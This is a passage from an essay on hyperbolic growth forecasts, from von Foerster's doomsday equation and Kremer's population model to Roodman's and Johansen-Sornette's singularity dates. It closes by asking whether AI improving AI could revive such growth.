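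They argued more seriously that the date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed to know it to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. But that 4 per cent is a share of calendar time. In population terms they extrapolated much further, from data covering fewer than five doublings to a date by which the population would have doubled infinitely many times.

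None of them expected an infinite population. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) describes the date as the point where the equation stops giving physically reasonable results. The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" in order to argue for cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

The forecast population could reach infinity only if the growth rate itself kept rising. Ta Nea makes the common mistake of attributing the forecast to population continuing to grow at its 1960 rate. At a constant 2 per cent a year, the population would have reached only about 11 billion by 2026.

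### How the curve failed

The table compares the formula with actual population and with an exponential that starts from the 1960 population and continues the 1950s growth rate of 1.8 per cent a year. Populations are in billions, and growth rates are yearly averages over the previous ten years. The actual figures up to 1990 come from a table in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and later figures are United Nations estimates.

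| Year | Formula | Exponential | Actual | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The formula seemed accurate for thirty years. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections. But the exponential was more accurate still, so the formula's success in those decades was not evidence that growth was hyperbolic.

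Population growth slowed long before the total fell below the curve. It peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the late 1960s, fell to the formula's rate in the 1970s and has been below it ever since. Because population had been above the curve in 1960, the total stayed ahead for another two decades. The title of Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science*, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, was true of the total but no longer of the growth rate. IBTimes UK dates the total's fall below the curve to about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994.

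Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so von Foerster's remedy roughly came about. There is little reason to accept the claim, in a social media post reproduced by Ta Nea, that the paper's forecast helped prove itself wrong. Canal 26 attributes the falling birth rate to urbanisation, better access to education and other social changes. The formula could not account for these changes because it calculated the growth rate from population size alone, with no separate term for fertility.

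### Why population grew faster as it got larger

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a loose argument about cooperation. Kremer, an economist, later gave a more precise reason why population might follow such a curve. He began with the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Kremer then assumed, following Malthus, that people turned better technology into larger populations instead of higher incomes. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

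dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the equation for self-improving AI, dA/dt = kA^p, with p equal to 2, and its solution is a hyperbola with q equal to 1. Kremer's estimates go back a million years and fit the pattern broadly. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by about 0.04 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.07 per cent a year from then until 1600.

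He also found a test that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The chance of all five regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 120.

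This is good evidence that population mattered, although there were only five regions and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model did much worse at predicting amounts. When Kremer set its one free parameter to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate he used.

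Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Technology can improve faster and faster, but people can have children only so quickly, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Rising incomes first lead people to have more surviving children and then, once incomes are high, fewer. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines.

Kremer knew that population growth had peaked more than twenty years before he wrote, but the break was still hard to find in his data. A standard statistical test for a change in the relationship in 1970 found little evidence of one when he gave longer periods more weight, although the unweighted version did find evidence. Birth rates would have been a better guide to the end of the trend. France's, for example, had been falling since around 1800, but rapid population growth elsewhere hid such declines in the world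 total.

### New dates for the singularity

The projected date of the singularity moved after population growth slowed. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) put it at 2052, give or take ten years. They used population estimates from the year 0 to 1998, world economic output over the same period, and stock indices, including two centuries of the Dow Jones.

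They obtained that range by refitting the curve to eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed. Seven gave similar results. The exception was the version that ended in 1970, the closest to what a forecaster would have had when growth peaked. The range also depends on their choice of equation, a hyperbola with oscillations that get shorter as the singularity approaches. Without the oscillations, the same data gave a singularity date of 2078.

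Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, not as a prediction that anything would become infinite. They compared it to a spinning coin, which rattles faster and faster until friction stops it. By 2001 they knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they took the slowdown to mean that humanity had already entered the transition. On this interpretation, continued acceleration and a slowdown both support the singularity, so the population data could hardly have refuted it.

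Their forecast for the stock market was easier to check. They extrapolated their curve to a Dow Jones index of 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied economic output instead of population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. In his data, output rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019. He added random shocks to the growth equation so that plagues and lucky inventions could delay or hasten growth for centuries. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite.

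Those odds apply only if the model is right, and Roodman's own test suggests that it is missing something. He fitted the model to the data up to each point and then checked how well it predicted the next one. It underestimated the Industrial Revolution, as output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The model is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades, however well its curve fits the past twelve thousand years.

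Roodman regards a prediction of infinite output as a sign that a model has left the range in which it is accurate. He suggests that beyond that range, the time new technology takes to spread might keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. Natural resources might also run out, and when he added them to a simulation, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that a wide variety of futures is plausible. If hyperbolic growth returns, he considers AI the most plausible cause.

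### A smooth curve or a few separate jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether there was ever a hyperbolic trend to explain. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson (2000) points out that the figures for earlier periods come from an author who never published them in a peer-reviewed journal and cited no sources.

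Plausible errors in the population estimates are enough to remove the acceleration. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 per cent a year after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, growth instead fell from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year.

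Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does. Hanson had proposed a version with three exponential phases, for hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times as fast as the last. Overall, such a series looks much like a hyperbola. According to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson found that his data lay roughly on a hyperbola ending in 2050, with bumps at the transitions.

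Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a reply to Garfinkel that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that removing them leaves the question open instead of favouring separate phases. Three exponentials also need more parameters than one hyperbola, and they fit badly after 1500, when the data are most reliable. This reply is fair for the centuries when growth was speeding up, but neither account predicts the steady growth of recent decades well.

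Roodman added, in a comment on the same essay, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to the size of the economy, which a singularity doesn't require. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output, and any constant power above zero produces a singularity. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past. But he noted that separate phases don't rule out an explosion, since Hanson's pattern implies that output in the next phase could double within days or weeks.

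The debate weakens the evidence that ancient growth was hyperbolic, so the pattern is less certain than it looks on a smooth chart. The evidence for accelerating growth is strongest for the last few centuries before the slowdown, which cover far fewer doublings than the full series.

### How software differs from population

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the long acceleration to the fact that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate. This feedback loop broke when higher output stopped leading to more people. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) suggests that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers without population growth. Kremer's mechanism would then have a close counterpart in software, because better software allows the same computers to run more AI researchers, much as better farming allowed the same land to feed more potential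 inventors.

Falling fertility has no direct counterpart in AI. Prosperity led parents to choose smaller families, but a company that earns more from its AI systems has a reason to run more of them. It could still use the gains to cut prices and serve more customers instead. That would weaken the feedback, just as population growth slowed when people took the benefits of technology as higher incomes instead of more children.

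Software could also run into the other limit in Kremer's model, an input that grows too slowly. Births could not keep pace with technology, and the supply of computing power for experiments may not keep pace with a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. A hyperbola can describe growth over many orders of magnitude, but its formula leaves out the conditions that allow the growth. A curve fitted to AI's past performance would therefore not predict a shortage of computing power, just as von Foerster's curve did not predict falling birth rates.

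The AI record is weaker evidence than the population record in one respect. The feedback Kremer described, in which people produce ideas that support more people, was at work throughout the period his data cover. But for most of the period since 2019, people did nearly all the research that improved AI. Even a hyperbola that fitted AI's progress perfectly would therefore be based mainly on years when the feedback that is supposed to produce the singularity, AI improving AI, had barely begun.
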